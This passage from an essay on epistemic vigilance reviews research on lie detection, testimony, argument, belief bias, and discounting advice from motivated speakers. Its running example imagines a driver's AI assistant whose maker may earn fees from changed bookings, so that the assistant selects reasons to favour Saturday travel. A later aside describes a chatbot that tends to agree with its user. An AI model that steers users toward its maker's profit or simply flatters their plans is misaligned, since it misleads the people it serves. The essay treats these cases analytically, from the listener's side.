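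The reply works well against part of Michaelian's account. Reputation can deter a liar only if listeners find out that he lied, remember it and trust him less, but they can find out later. If a lie would gain a seller $100 and a reputation for lying would cost her $2,000, a one-in-ten chance that the buyer discovers the truth next month makes the lie unprofitable on average. Figures on how well people spot lies from a speaker's manner don't measure that chance. Michaelian accepts that people often discover lies later, from physical evidence or from someone else, but he calls this a normal sensitivity to evidence and reserves "vigilance" for detection in real time. That definition is narrower than the one Sperber and colleagues used for vigilance toward a source, which includes a four-year-old who stops believing a puppet because of its earlier mistakes.

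Lying also takes mental effort partly because listeners may doubt what they hear. If people believed anything they were told, a liar would have little need to watch his own behaviour or the listener's face.

Sperber's reply is weaker on the other costs of lying. Suppressing the truth takes effort even when the listener is gullible, and people can feel guilty about lies that nobody will ever discover. Listeners also forget who told them things, which makes punishment less likely. If honesty depends mainly on vigilance, people should lie much more when they can't be caught, whereas Michaelian's internal costs would keep most of them honest. Sperber's argument that vigilance deters lying does not show whether vigilance or these internal costs matter more. It does show that vigilance could play a major part even though people are poor at detecting lies, so Michaelian cannot infer from poor detection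 that vigilance plays a minor one. But it does not support the idea that people can sense a stranger's dishonesty. Guilt and mental effort also do not obviously restrain a chatbot, so users have less reason to assume that its statements are honest by default just because most people's are.

### Whether testimony needs independent support

Even if people do monitor speakers, they might not be obliged to. Philosophers disagree about what a listener needs to know something on another person's word. *Reductionists* say she needs support from beliefs she did not get from testimony, such as her own observation that the speaker is usually right. John Locke was similarly strict, and wrote that other people's opinions make us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they happen to be true. *Anti-reductionists* such as Reid and Burge say she may accept what she hears unless she has reason to doubt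 it.

Strict reductionism is difficult to satisfy. A child in Koenig and Harris's experiment can see that one of the two speakers called a ball a shoe, but she knows that the object is called a ball only because other people taught her the word. Her evidence about the speakers therefore depends on earlier testimony, which she could hardly have checked in the same way.

Anti-reductionists sometimes argue from the nature of language. David Lewis and Donald Davidson held that people could not share a language unless they generally used it truthfully, because words would otherwise never have acquired stable meanings. This supports trusting testimony in general, but it gives less reason to trust a used-car dealer, since words can keep their meanings even if many people lie about cars.

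Elizabeth Fricker, a reductionist, makes the more manageable demand that a listener monitor the particular speaker for signs of untrustworthiness. She thinks a listener who trusts blindly is gullible. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) uses research on lie detection to argue against her. If monitoring a speaker is about as reliable as trusting him blindly, monitoring cannot be what justifies the listener's belief. Fricker could answer that, besides the speaker's manner, a listener can consider his record, what he stands to gain and whether his claim is plausible. The 54% figure from the lie-detection research does not measure how well listeners do that.

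If the driver's assistant was wrong about a road last month, Burge and Fricker would agree that she has some reason to doubt its snow forecast. Their dispute matters to her when she has no record to go on, for example because she installed the assistant that morning. Fricker would then want her to look for signs of reliability before she believes the forecast, while Burge's principle would let her accept it straight away. Reid's version of the principle is harder to apply to an assistant because it relies on the natural honesty of human speakers.

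## Convincing someone who does not trust you: coherence checking and argument

Even when a listener knows nothing about a speaker's record, she can compare what he says with what she already believes. Sperber and colleagues call this coherence checking, and give the example of a listener who believes that Gil is a doctor and is told by Lucy that he is only 22. The two claims don't logically contradict each other, but the listener is very sure that becoming a doctor takes many years, so she can hardly believe both.

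If she had learned Gil's age by seeing his passport, she would probably just change her mind. People usually trust their senses over their memory. Someone who thinks Joan is in the garden and then hears her talking in the living room immediately updates his belief about where she is. Speech is different because the speaker may be mistaken or lying, so the listener has several options:

- She can reject the claim. This is the obvious choice when the source is unreliable, such as a drunk in the street who announces that there is a white elephant around the corner.
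- She can correct her own belief. If she had guessed from Gil's face that he was in his early twenties and he tells her he is 29, she will take his word for it, because he knows his age and she was only guessing.
- If she is confident in both the speaker and her own belief, she has to lower her confidence in at least one of them. With Lucy, she must either doubt that Gil is a doctor or trust Lucy less.

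The listener's choice between these options depends on how firmly she holds each belief. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber suggest that people tend to make whichever revision restores coherence most easily, and that this often means accepting what a trusted speaker says. When no option is clearly better, the listener has to think consciously about how good her grounds are for each belief.

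Suppose, for illustration, that the listener is 80% sure that Gil is a doctor, that no doctor is 22, and that one in 20 non-doctors who look like Gil is 22. Lucy always recognises a 22-year-old, but she also mistakes 1% of people of other ages for 22-year-olds. In 10,000 such cases, she would say "22" 199 times. She would be wrong about 80 doctors and 19 non-doctors, and right about 100 non-doctors. After hearing Lucy say that Gil is 22, the listener should be about 40% sure that he is a doctor (80 out of 199) and about 50% sure that Lucy is right (100 out of 199). If Lucy made this mistake 5% of the time, the listener should still be 67% sure that Gil is a doctor. The listener doesn't have to reject just one belief, since the conflict can make her less sure both that Gil is a doctor and that Lucy is right.

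### Only the beliefs that come to mind

Nobody can check a new claim against everything they know. Sperber and colleagues propose that listeners check it only against the beliefs they have already brought to mind to understand the speaker. As in the champagne example, a listener looks for what would make a remark worth hearing. According to Sperber and Wilson, a remark can be worth hearing because it leads to a new conclusion when combined with what the listener believes, makes her more or less sure of something, or contradicts a belief and leads her to revise it. She may therefore notice a conflict just by working out why the remark matters, and the check takes little extra effort.

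The drawback is that the check depends on the topic of conversation. If Lucy mentions Gil's age while explaining why he can't hire a car, the listener may think about car hire and never about his job. She could then go on believing both that he is 22 and that he is a doctor. This may also help explain Lisa Fazio's finding about repeated falsehoods, since her participants had the relevant knowledge but perhaps did not think of it.

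The check can also lead a listener to reject a true claim because she did not think of the beliefs that would have supported it. And if her existing beliefs are false, a false claim may fit them perfectly.

### Steve's visits to New York

A speaker can help prevent the second of these errors. Sperber and colleagues adapt an example from Grice in which Andy and Barbara are in Boston, gossiping about their friend Steve. Andy says that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he does, but she expects Andy to disagree if she simply says so. Instead she replies, "He has been paying a lot of visits to New York lately."

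Andy understands that Barbara is suggesting Steve may have a girlfriend in New York. He doesn't have to trust her judgement about this. If he had already noticed Steve's visits there, her remark reminds him of a belief he wasn't using, and he can see for himself that a girlfriend would explain the visits. It would then be somewhat incoherent for him to accept the visits as evidence and stay just as sure that Steve is single.

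In a second version, Andy mentions the visits himself and still concludes that Steve is single. Barbara then has no new fact to offer and only needs to point out the connection, perhaps by saying, "If he had a girlfriend in New York, that would explain his visits." Words such as "if" and "but" help a listener see which of his beliefs to put together.

The example also shows the limits of this method. Steve might be visiting New York for work, so Andy can accept Barbara's premise and still reasonably doubt her conclusion. Only a deductively valid argument makes it strictly inconsistent to accept the premises and deny the conclusion. Most everyday arguments just make the conclusion more likely.

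Mercier and Sperber describe two options for a speaker whose listener won't simply take her word for something. She can give evidence that she is reliable on the topic, for instance by mentioning that she is a doctor when the subject is health. If she can't do this, she can argue from premises that the listener already believes or will accept on trust. When the driver tells her AI assistant "I don't trust you on this", the assistant may well be unable to use the first option. But if she had once told it that she got stuck on the same road in snow two years ago, it could remind her of that. She could confirm this from her own memory, without having to trust the assistant.

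### Reasoning as a tool for argument

Mercier and Sperber think this use of argument explains why humans reason at all. By "reasoning" they mean accepting a conclusion while being aware of the reasons for it. Most inference lacks this awareness. Someone who hears Joan's voice and concludes that she is in the living room does not consider any premises. According to their *argumentative theory of reasoning*, reasoning evolved mainly so that people could produce arguments to convince vigilant listeners and evaluate the arguments others gave them.

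Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning is mainly for convincing other people. The usual view, which goes back at least to Descartes, is that it is for improving one's own beliefs and decisions. They accept that reasoning sometimes does this, just as people use their feet for running even though feet are better adapted to walking. But if reasoning were mainly for correcting one's own mistakes, it would be strange that people mostly use it to justify what they already think. This habit makes more sense if the aim is to convince someone else, because a speaker who wants to persuade Andy that Steve has a girlfriend has little use for reasons to think Steve is single.

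The theory also predicts that people will be lazy when they produce arguments. Instead of preparing a full case, Barbara can offer one quick reason. If Andy objects that Steve's firm has an office in New York, he shows her which further argument she needs, and she can answer that Steve only goes there at weekends. But the theory predicts that people will be demanding when they evaluate what others say, since accepting a bad argument could mislead them. Mercier argues in *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology* that these biases make it hazardous to reason alone but can be a smart way to divide labour in an argument, because each side looks for reasons in its own favour and checks the other's.

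Some evidence suggests that people evaluate arguments well when they care about the answer. In a 1979 study, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had students hear arguments for introducing a comprehensive exam for seniors. Some heard strong arguments, such as data showing that graduate schools prefer applicants who have passed one. Others heard weak arguments, such as a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should take the exam because graduate students have to. Among students the exam would affect, the strong arguments were much more persuasive than the weak ones.

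### Groups and the selection task

If people are better at judging others' arguments than their own, they should solve problems better in groups. Psychologists have often tested this with the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The participant has to say which cards she must turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, which can't break it whatever is on the back.

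About 9% of people solve the task alone. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, groups that discussed it solved it 70% of the time in one condition and 80% in another. Later studies found smaller improvements. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) cites one in which success rose from 9% to 50% and another in which it rose from 20% to 63%.

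Groups would do somewhat better than individuals even if discussion only spread an answer that one member had already found. If each person has a 9% chance of solving the task, 38% of groups of five will include at least one solver (1 − 0.91⁵). Moshman and Geil's groups did much better than this, so their members probably worked out parts of the answer together. The later rise from 20% to 63% is less impressive, since 59% of groups of four would include at least one solver if each person had a 20% chance. But even then, the solver has to convince people who chose other cards.

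Mercier and Sperber reject critics' suggestion that groups simply defer to whoever seems cleverest. They point to transcripts of the discussions, in which most participants changed their minds only once someone had thoroughly convinced them that their first answer was wrong. It would also be hard to pick out the right person by intelligence, which correlates only 0.33 with success on the task. Other evidence counts against the suggestion that people try harder in groups. Psychologists have generally found that groups fall short of their potential, and paying people to do well, even substantial amounts, mostly fails to improve their reasoning.

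*Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (2007), by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu, raises a more serious difficulty. They replaced discussion with competitive auctions, in which participants had conflicting incentives, and participants learned as much about the selection task as they did from discussing it. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to feedback from the payoffs and pooled information. So people can learn the right answer from each other without anyone arguing for it, which means that better performance in groups is not enough to show that argument is responsible, and the transcripts are better evidence for that.

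The experiments also can't settle why reasoning evolved. Mercier and Sperber accept that skill in arguing is compatible with other accounts of what reasoning is mainly for. Their own theory, however, would fail if people turned out to be bad at evaluating arguments.

### People who rejected their own arguments

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) compared more directly how people treat their own arguments and those of others. In the first experiment, 237 Americans solved five short logic problems online. For each, they chose one of five answers and wrote a reason for it. They then saw the problems again, with a reminder of their own answer and with a different answer and argument, supposedly from another participant. They could keep their answer or change it.

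For one problem, the experimenters switched the two answers. In the reminder, participants saw an answer they had not given presented as their own, and their own answer and argument presented as the "other participant's". Afterwards, 53% said they had noticed a switch. Trouche and colleagues looked at the rest, who apparently believed they were judging a stranger's argument.

A second experiment, with 174 people, added a first step in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer. They then argued for that answer in writing and could change it before the switch.

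| Participants who missed the switch | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been right | 41% | 43% |

Writing an argument seems to have done little to help participants notice their mistakes. In the second experiment, they changed 17% of their wrong intuitive answers and 13% of their right ones while writing, and the difference was not significant. But when they thought the same arguments were someone else's, they rejected most of the bad ones.

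*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover magazine article about the study, points out that the people who noticed the switch tended to have done well on the problems. The others may not have been paying much attention, which could explain why they wrote poor arguments. Inattention does not so easily explain why they later rejected more arguments for wrong answers than for right ones, since inattentive people would presumably reject both about equally.

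There is another explanation for that difference, though. When a participant had answered wrongly, the reminder attributed the right answer to her, and she may have kept it because she recognised that it was right, without finding any flaw in her old argument. Participants were also only moderately good at telling good arguments from bad ones. One of the two answers was always right, so guessing would have given them the right answer half the time. They ended up with it 62% of the time in the first experiment and 64% in the second. They were strict about arguments they attributed to others, and they rejected over 40% of their own good arguments. This fits Mercier's view that people often err by rejecting what they should accept.

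### Believable conclusions

People also judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. Psychologists call this *belief bias*, and have studied it since the 1980s by asking people whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Massolo and colleagues, for example, used this argument: no writer is an actress, and some actresses are famous women, so some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because the premises would still be true if every writer were a famous woman who doesn't act.

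Massolo and colleagues gave eight such arguments to 239 Argentinian students, half of whom worked alone. The average scores of those who worked alone imply that they accepted these shares of each kind of argument:

| Conclusion | Valid argument | Invalid argument |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | 84% | 39% |
| Unbelievable | 53% | 13% |

Trouche and colleagues reply that their account predicts belief bias. People check an argument only superficially when they agree with its conclusion, and they always agree with the conclusions of arguments they produce themselves. When they disagree, they become both more critical and better at separating valid arguments from invalid ones. The Argentinian figures support only the claim that disagreement makes people more critical. The students were much more critical of arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but they accepted valid arguments more often than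 invalid ones by about the same margin for both kinds of conclusion (45 and 40 percentage points).

This matters even if people consider every argument they hear. Suppose someone hears ten arguments for her view and ten against it, and five on each side are valid. At the students' rates, she would accept about six of the arguments for her view and three of those against it. She would become more confident, although the two sides were equally good. A driver who wants to leave on Friday could become more determined to do so after a balanced discussion of when to travel.

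Belief bias is not always a mistake, however. Another argument in the study has the premises that some wolves have long forelimbs and that all animals with long forelimbs fly, and the conclusion that some wolves fly. The argument is valid, so students who called it invalid were wrong about the logic. But anyone who heard it in conversation should use coherence checking to reject the conclusion and infer that one of the premises is false. The students had to ignore what they knew about the world because the experimenters had asked only about validity, but a listener deciding what to believe has no reason to ignore it.

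Discussion does not reliably remove the bias. The other half of the students worked in groups of three to five. They did better than individuals on valid arguments (81% correct, against 68%) but worse on invalid arguments with believable conclusions (about 50%, against 61%). Massolo and colleagues seem to have counted each group member as a separate respondent in their statistical test, even though each group gave a joint answer, so the second difference is less certain than they report. In a follow-up study, 115 students answered alone and then in groups, and discussion again did not improve their judgements of invalid arguments.

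Mercier and Sperber can accommodate this result, since they hold that groups reason well when members disagree. If everyone finds the conclusion believable, nobody has much reason to look for a flaw. Members who already agree may instead give each other more reasons for their view and become more extreme. Moshman has likewise written that groups can be either more or less rational than their members. The benefit of arguing with others therefore depends on someone being willing to object. A user who discusses her plan with a chatbot that tends to agree with her would lack this benefit.

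### Premises taken on trust

An argument may not convince someone who distrusts the speaker if he has only her word for its premises. Andy may not have noticed Steve's visits to New York, so he would have to rely on Barbara's word for them. If he distrusts her, he can doubt the visits as easily as he could have doubted her claim about the girlfriend.

Sperber and colleagues allow that Andy, if he hasn't noticed the visits, is likely to take Barbara's word for them. He has less reason to doubt her about visits she could have observed than about a girlfriend she is only guessing exists. He could also ask Steve where he has been, which is less awkward than asking about his love life. So the argument still requires trust, but in a claim that is easier to accept or check. This doesn't help if Barbara is willing to invent the visits, or if she knows that Steve's mother is ill in New York and doesn't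 mention it. In the second case all her premises are true, and Andy would need to ask about other explanations to discover the problem.

Distrust might also affect how a listener judges the reasoning itself, even when she accepts every premise. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that a speaker's status affects how much effort people put into understanding his reasons, but not what they conclude for a given amount of effort. They cite an experiment by Trouche, Shao and Mercier in which people read equally strong arguments from sources they highly trusted or highly distrusted. The source did not seem to affect how people evaluated the arguments.

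That result is encouraging for speakers whom people distrust, though failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. Distrust can also still have a lot of influence if the prediction is right. If a listener makes no effort to evaluate an argument because of who is making it, its quality can't affect her. If she does evaluate it, finding no flaw is weaker evidence when the speaker could have argued just as fluently for the opposite conclusion, as a chatbot often can. She may then have grounds for not believing an argument she can't answer, but those grounds concern the speaker and how the argument was produced, and she would still have to state them.

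## An adviser who earns a commission: how much should a motive discount advice?

The most familiar reason to doubt a speaker is that he gains if the listener agrees. Suppose the driver finds out that the maker of her assistant earns a fee whenever a user moves a hotel booking. She has some reason to doubt its advice to travel on Saturday, but she doesn't know how much to discount it. Sperber and colleagues made benevolence one of the two conditions of a reliable informant, but gave no rule for how much to discount advice when the adviser earns a commission.

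Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) give such a rule in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*. They build on the Rational Speech Acts framework, a mathematical theory of how listeners work out what a speaker means by considering why he chose his words. For example, someone whose pet is either a dog or an elephant will say "my pet barks" rather than "my pet is a mammal", because the listener can identify the animal only from the first remark. Their model allows for speakers who fall between the helpful speaker of most such models and the pure opponent of models of deception.

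### Reasoning backwards from a recommendation

In their model, the speaker decides what to say by considering a joint reward:

λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S

R_L is what the listener gains if she takes an action, and R_S is what the speaker gains if she takes it, such as a commission. λ (lambda) measures the speaker's benevolence. At λ = 1 he cares only about her gain, at λ = 0 only about his own, and at λ = 0.5 about both equally.

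The speaker considers what a listener who took each possible statement at face value would probably do, and how much joint reward would result. He tends to choose the statement with the highest expected reward. Another number, β, sets how consistently he does this. At β = 0 he picks a statement at random, and when β is very large he always chooses the best one.

A vigilant listener judges an adviser's recommendation by asking how likely he would have been to make it if the option were good for her, and how likely if it were bad. By Bayes' rule, the recommendation should make her more confident that the option is good only if he is more likely to recommend a good option than a bad one. If she is unsure how large his commission is or how benevolent he is, she averages over the values she considers possible.

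In this example with invented numbers, an adviser recommends one of two credit cards. The first is worth either 1 or 0 to the listener, who initially thinks these equally likely. The second is worth 0.5 to her and nothing to the adviser. He recommends the first card with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βD)), where D is the first card's joint reward minus the second's, and β is 6.

If he earns no commission and λ is 0.5, a good card has a joint reward of 0.5 and the alternative has 0.25. The difference, D, is 0.25, so he recommends the good card 82% of the time. If the card is bad, D is −0.25 and he recommends it only 18% of the time. If he recommends a card, she should therefore be 82% sure that it is good (0.82/(0.82 + 0.18)). A commission worth 1 to him adds 0.5 to the card's joint reward whether it is good or bad. He would then recommend a bad card 82% of the time, so she learns very little from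 his recommendation.

| Benevolence (λ) | Commission | Recommends a good card | Recommends a bad card | Her belief that the card is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 82% | 18% | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 99% | 82% | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | none | 94% | 6% | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 96% | 11% | 0.90 |

Statisticians call this *explaining away*. If a lawn is wet, rain is a likely cause, but it becomes less likely once you learn that the sprinkler was on. Similarly, the card's quality could explain the recommendation, but so could the commission. The commission explains much less when the adviser is benevolent, because he would rarely recommend a bad card to earn it.

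In this example, the commission moves the listener's confidence most of the way back to the 50% she started with, but never below it. A motive of this kind is a reason for ignoring a recommendation, but not for believing the opposite. If the assistant's maker earns a fee for Saturday bookings, the driver may give its advice little weight, but she hasn't learned that Friday is safer. Advice against the speaker's interest is especially informative. If the adviser with λ = 0.5 gives up his commission by recommending the other card, the listener should be about 94% sure that the first card is bad, compared with 82% if he had no commission to lose.

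Often the listener doesn't know whether the adviser earns a commission. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that he does, and λ is 0.5, his recommendation should make her 70% sure that the card is good. Learning that he earns one would lower this to 55%, and learning that he doesn't would raise it to 82%. So it could matter whether a chatbot discloses its purpose.

### Credit cards, houses and prescriptions

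In two preregistered experiments, Oktar and colleagues tested whether people reason this way (*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, 2025). In the first, 626 Americans imagined receiving advice about a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. In the credit-card scenario, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and earned a referral bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. The other scenarios also had four advisers and four incentives, so each participant judged 16 combinations. For each one, they rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the recommended option was much better than the others. They also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how much the adviser would value each incentive, and the experimenters used these ratings for λ and R_S.

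People trusted advice less as the incentive rose, but the drop was smaller for advisers they considered benevolent. Across the 16 combinations, the model's average predictions correlated with people's average ratings at .96 for credit cards, .94 for houses and .99 for prescriptions. The model predicted individuals' ratings less well, with an average correlation of .60.

These correlations are very high, but they are weaker evidence for the model than they seem. The experimenters fitted three parameters to the ratings, including one that rescaled benevolence. A heuristic with no fitted parameters, which subtracts the speaker's incentive from his benevolence, fit the ratings slightly better. The model did better only at predicting how much less a bonus mattered when the adviser was more benevolent. The design may also have encouraged orderly answers, since someone who rates the same friend's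 advice at $0, $10, $100 and $1,000 can easily see what the experimenters are varying. Participants also risked no money by believing an imagined friend, and in a real conversation they might not think about his bonus at all.

People may also discount advice more than the worked example justifies. In a smaller experiment with 77 people, Oktar and colleagues found that ratings could fall below the neutral point when a stranger recommended the card. They suggest that participants considered that the card might be bad for them, a possibility the simulations had left out. Participants may also have suspected that companies pay large bonuses to sell poor cards. The bonus would then be evidence about the card itself, and disbelieving the stranger would be reasonable.

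### When the listener shares the bonus

The second experiment distinguished the model from the heuristic more clearly. Oktar and colleagues changed the three scenarios so that what benefited the adviser usually benefited the listener too. The adviser and the new cardholder split the referral bonus equally, high commissions came with good houses at a steep discount, and drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. The heuristic still implies that people should trust advice less as the incentive rises, but the model implies they should trust it more, because a large reward for the adviser is now evidence of a large reward for the listener.

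The model's parameter ρ measures how closely the two rewards are linked. At ρ = 0 they are independent, and at ρ = 1 a good outcome for the speaker is always a good outcome for the listener. With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.6 in the earlier illustration, a listener who hears a recommendation should be 53% sure that the card is good if there is no commission, and 83% sure if there is one. This nearly reverses the earlier result, in which the commission lowered her confidence from 82% to 55%.

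The 555 participants behaved as the model predicts, and trusted advice more when the incentive was larger. The model's predictions correlated at .96 with average ratings in all three scenarios, while the heuristic's correlated negatively (between −.21 and −.59). So people can consider whether an adviser's gain comes at their expense, rather than simply distrusting anyone who stands to gain.

But the experimenters gave participants a lot of help in understanding that the rewards were linked. They explained the link, asked a question about it, told participants whether they had answered correctly and explained it again. They also excluded 83 people who failed to understand it. In the credit-card scenario, a $1,000 bonus gives the listener $500, which makes the card a better choice even if she ignores what the adviser says. In the illustration, the linked commission alone raises her confidence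 to 80%, and the recommendation adds only three points. Some of the rise in "trust" may therefore be a response to the bonus rather than to the speaker. The medical scenario is less open to this objection, since payments for past success are some evidence of the doctor's competence.

Oktar and colleagues also concede that a heuristic that adds the incentive instead of subtracting it would work in the second experiment, and that people may switch between the two heuristics. They reply that someone who always picked the right one would be doing roughly what the model prescribes. This is a fair defence of the model as a standard for good reasoning, but it doesn't explain how people meet that standard.

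The standard also depends on the listener's estimate of the speaker's benevolence. If she takes λ to be 0, and the two rewards are independent, no recommendation from him can change her mind, since he would make it whether or not the option was good for her. Oktar and colleagues suggest that this could help explain political polarisation. Two people may hear the same testimony and reason equally well, but respond differently because one assumes that speakers from the other party are selfish. If she reasons correctly from that assumption, any failure to respond to reasons must lie in how she reached it or in her refusal to revise it.

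### Weak evidence from a motivated speaker

A motive to mislead doesn't always lead people to lie. *Why Don't People Lie More?*, by Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, reports experiments in which most people asked to persuade someone told the truth even when they had an incentive to lie, because they mistakenly thought true messages would be more believable. But a persuader who sticks to the truth can still choose which truths to tell. In a randomised experiment reported in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) found that falsehoods were no more persuasive than selectively chosen facts. A listener therefore has to consider what the speaker could have said instead, as well as check each statement.

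A speaker's motive can make a true statement in favour of a conclusion count against it. Suppose a prosecutor's only evidence is one witness's circumstantial testimony. Taken alone, the testimony slightly supports guilt. But a prosecutor wants a conviction and would have presented something stronger if she had it, so a juror may reasonably conclude that the defendant is more likely to be innocent than before. Psychologists call this the *weak evidence effect*.

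Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this explanation with a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, and a judge can't. One contestant wins if the judge decides the sticks average more than five inches, and the other wins if she decides they average less. Each contestant may show the judge one stick. They can't lie about its length, and the judge knows what each of them wants.

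Suppose each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from one to nine, and the contestant who wants "longer" shows a six-inch stick. Before seeing any stick, the judge should think there is a 47% chance that the average is above five inches. If the contestant picked his stick at random, seeing it should raise this to 54%. But if he always shows his longest stick, none of the five is longer than six inches, and the chance falls to about 3%.

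The experimenters first asked 723 participants which stick each contestant would show from a sample set, and then had them act as the judge. About two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a weak stick, such as the six-inch one, they rated the contestant's side 34.7 on average, on a scale where 50 was neutral, so the stick counted against the side it was meant to support. The other participants' average was 50.1. This pattern is hard to explain unless people consider how the speaker chose the evidence. But Barnett and colleagues didn't control what people expected, and they note that the two groups might also have differed in attention or motivation.

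Even those who expected the strongest evidence changed their judgments far less than the illustration implies. That could be sensible if they thought contestants usually, but not always, showed their best stick. Some contestants might hold it back on purpose, since an adviser who wants to look neutral has reason not to use his strongest argument.

### How well people allow for omission

*A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. The paper simulates two kinds of listener. Credulous listeners, who assumed that the speaker wanted to inform them, learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easily misled by biased ones. Vigilant listeners, who considered what else the speaker could have said, learned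 more slowly from cooperative speakers but formed more accurate beliefs even when the speaker wanted only to persuade.

Real people seem to do less well than the vigilant listeners in these simulations. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up paper by Fang and colleagues, *Selective truths*, as finding that listeners lack this kind of vigilance.

The more facts a speaker could choose from, the more we should discount the one he selected. Suppose a drug does nothing, 10% of patients improve anyway, and the investigator wants to report three who improved. If he has treated only three patients, his chance of being able to do so is 0.1%. With ten patients it is 7%, and with 50 it is 89%. The same true report is therefore strong evidence that the drug works if he treated three patients, but almost no evidence if he treated 50.

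In an experiment, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, varied the number of clues available to a sender. The sender saw a hidden value and noisy clues to it, and could show a receiver at most one or three of them, depending on the version. The sender wanted the receiver to guess high, and the receiver wanted to guess correctly. In some versions the sender could show every clue he had, and in others he had 10 or 50 to choose from. The receiver always knew how many clues the sender had.

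Receivers became more sceptical as the number of available clues grew, so they understood that senders were choosing which clues to show. But their guesses were too high in every version. Their errors were about as large when senders withheld clues altogether as when senders showed only the best ones. A minority of senders declined to show high clues when the hidden value was low, apparently because they disliked deceiving people, but this did not justify receivers' optimism.

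In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) had people guess the size and position of a rectangle from someone else's clues. Some of the people giving clues were helpful, some chose clues at random, and others tried to mislead without lying. Participants usually realised when someone was unhelpful, but they struggled to identify the misleading strategies. Without explicit feedback, they assumed that a person meant to help, and even with it they didn't correct enough for misleading clues.

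In all these games, people adjust for selection, but they seem to adjust too little. Adjusting is harder outside the laboratory, because listeners rarely know how many facts a speaker had to choose from. The driver's assistant gave three reasons for travelling on Saturday. If its maker earns a fee for changed bookings, and the assistant could have drawn on dozens of facts about the two days, three true reasons may tell her little about which day is better. She could ask it for the best reasons to travel on Friday, although its choice of those could be biased too.

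Knowing about a motive can also make people better at examining an argument. *Beware of vested interests*, a paper on reasoning about scientific evidence, describes an experiment by Copeland, Gunawan and Bies-Hernandez in which participants judged logical arguments from either a highly regarded member of a community or a corrupt local politician. Participants were better at spotting invalid arguments when the politician made them, and about equally good at recognising valid ones from either person. If this result is reliable, it suggests that distrust can help people find flawed arguments without making them reject valid ones. The result is hard to reconcile with Trouche, Shao and Mercier's finding that trust in the source made no apparent difference to how people evaluated arguments.

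### Why people underuse good advice

People may believe motivated speakers too readily, but they also ignore a lot of advice that would help them. In a typical experiment, someone estimates a number, sees another person's estimate and may then revise her own. If both people are about equally accurate and make independent errors, she should average the two estimates, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. In *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty*, the average weight was 0.37. Psychologists call this underweighting *egocentric discounting*.

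Discounting advice this much would lose little of its benefit if people did it consistently. A constant weight of 0.37 would reduce a person's average squared error by 47%, compared with 50% for going halfway. But an average weight of 0.37 could also come from people who go halfway about three quarters of the time and ignore the advice otherwise, and they would reduce their error by only 37%. Most of the harm would then come from ignoring good advice completely.

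People may discount advice because they stay too close to the first number they thought of, or because they know the reasons for their own estimate but can't see the adviser's. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists both explanations and notes that they are compatible. Neither depends on whether the adviser might be lying.

*Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* uses vigilance to explain why people favour their own beliefs over conflicting advice. A person's perception evolved to give her reliable information, whereas other people have their own interests. When advice conflicts with her beliefs, the advice is therefore more likely to be unreliable, and she should favour her own view unless she trusts the adviser or hears a good argument.

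Watson and Morgan (2024), in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, tested this with an online task in which two players answered the same questions in turn. After a first attempt, the second player either received the first player's advice or saw the first player's actual answer, which the experimenters called spying. The pay-offs rewarded cooperation, competition or neither, depending on the condition.

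When the players were competing, advice was least honest, and information from the other player, whether advice or a real answer, had the least influence. Second players chose to spy when they had the choice. This is good evidence that people rely less on others when they have more reason to expect dishonesty. A mere tendency to stick to one's first number would not explain why influence was lowest under competition.

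It doesn't show that vigilance explains all or even most of the underuse. That would require people to make full use of information from someone who has no reason to mislead them. One of Watson and Morgan's results also fits the explanation poorly. Whatever the pay-offs, advice influenced second players more than spying did when they could choose which to see, but less when they couldn't. A vigilant player should give more weight to a real answer than to advice from a competitor, whether or not she had a choice. Perhaps the players who chose advice were simply more trusting.

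Defenders of the vigilance explanation can argue, as *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis, does, that people bring habits from ordinary life into the laboratory. Participants would earn more by taking more advice, but outside the laboratory trusting too much can do them serious harm. A few bad advisers are enough to justify the discount. Suppose that nine in ten advisers are as accurate as the listener and the tenth gives answers nearly three times as far from the truth. If she can't tell them apart, the best weight for their advice is about 0.37, the same as in the experiment.

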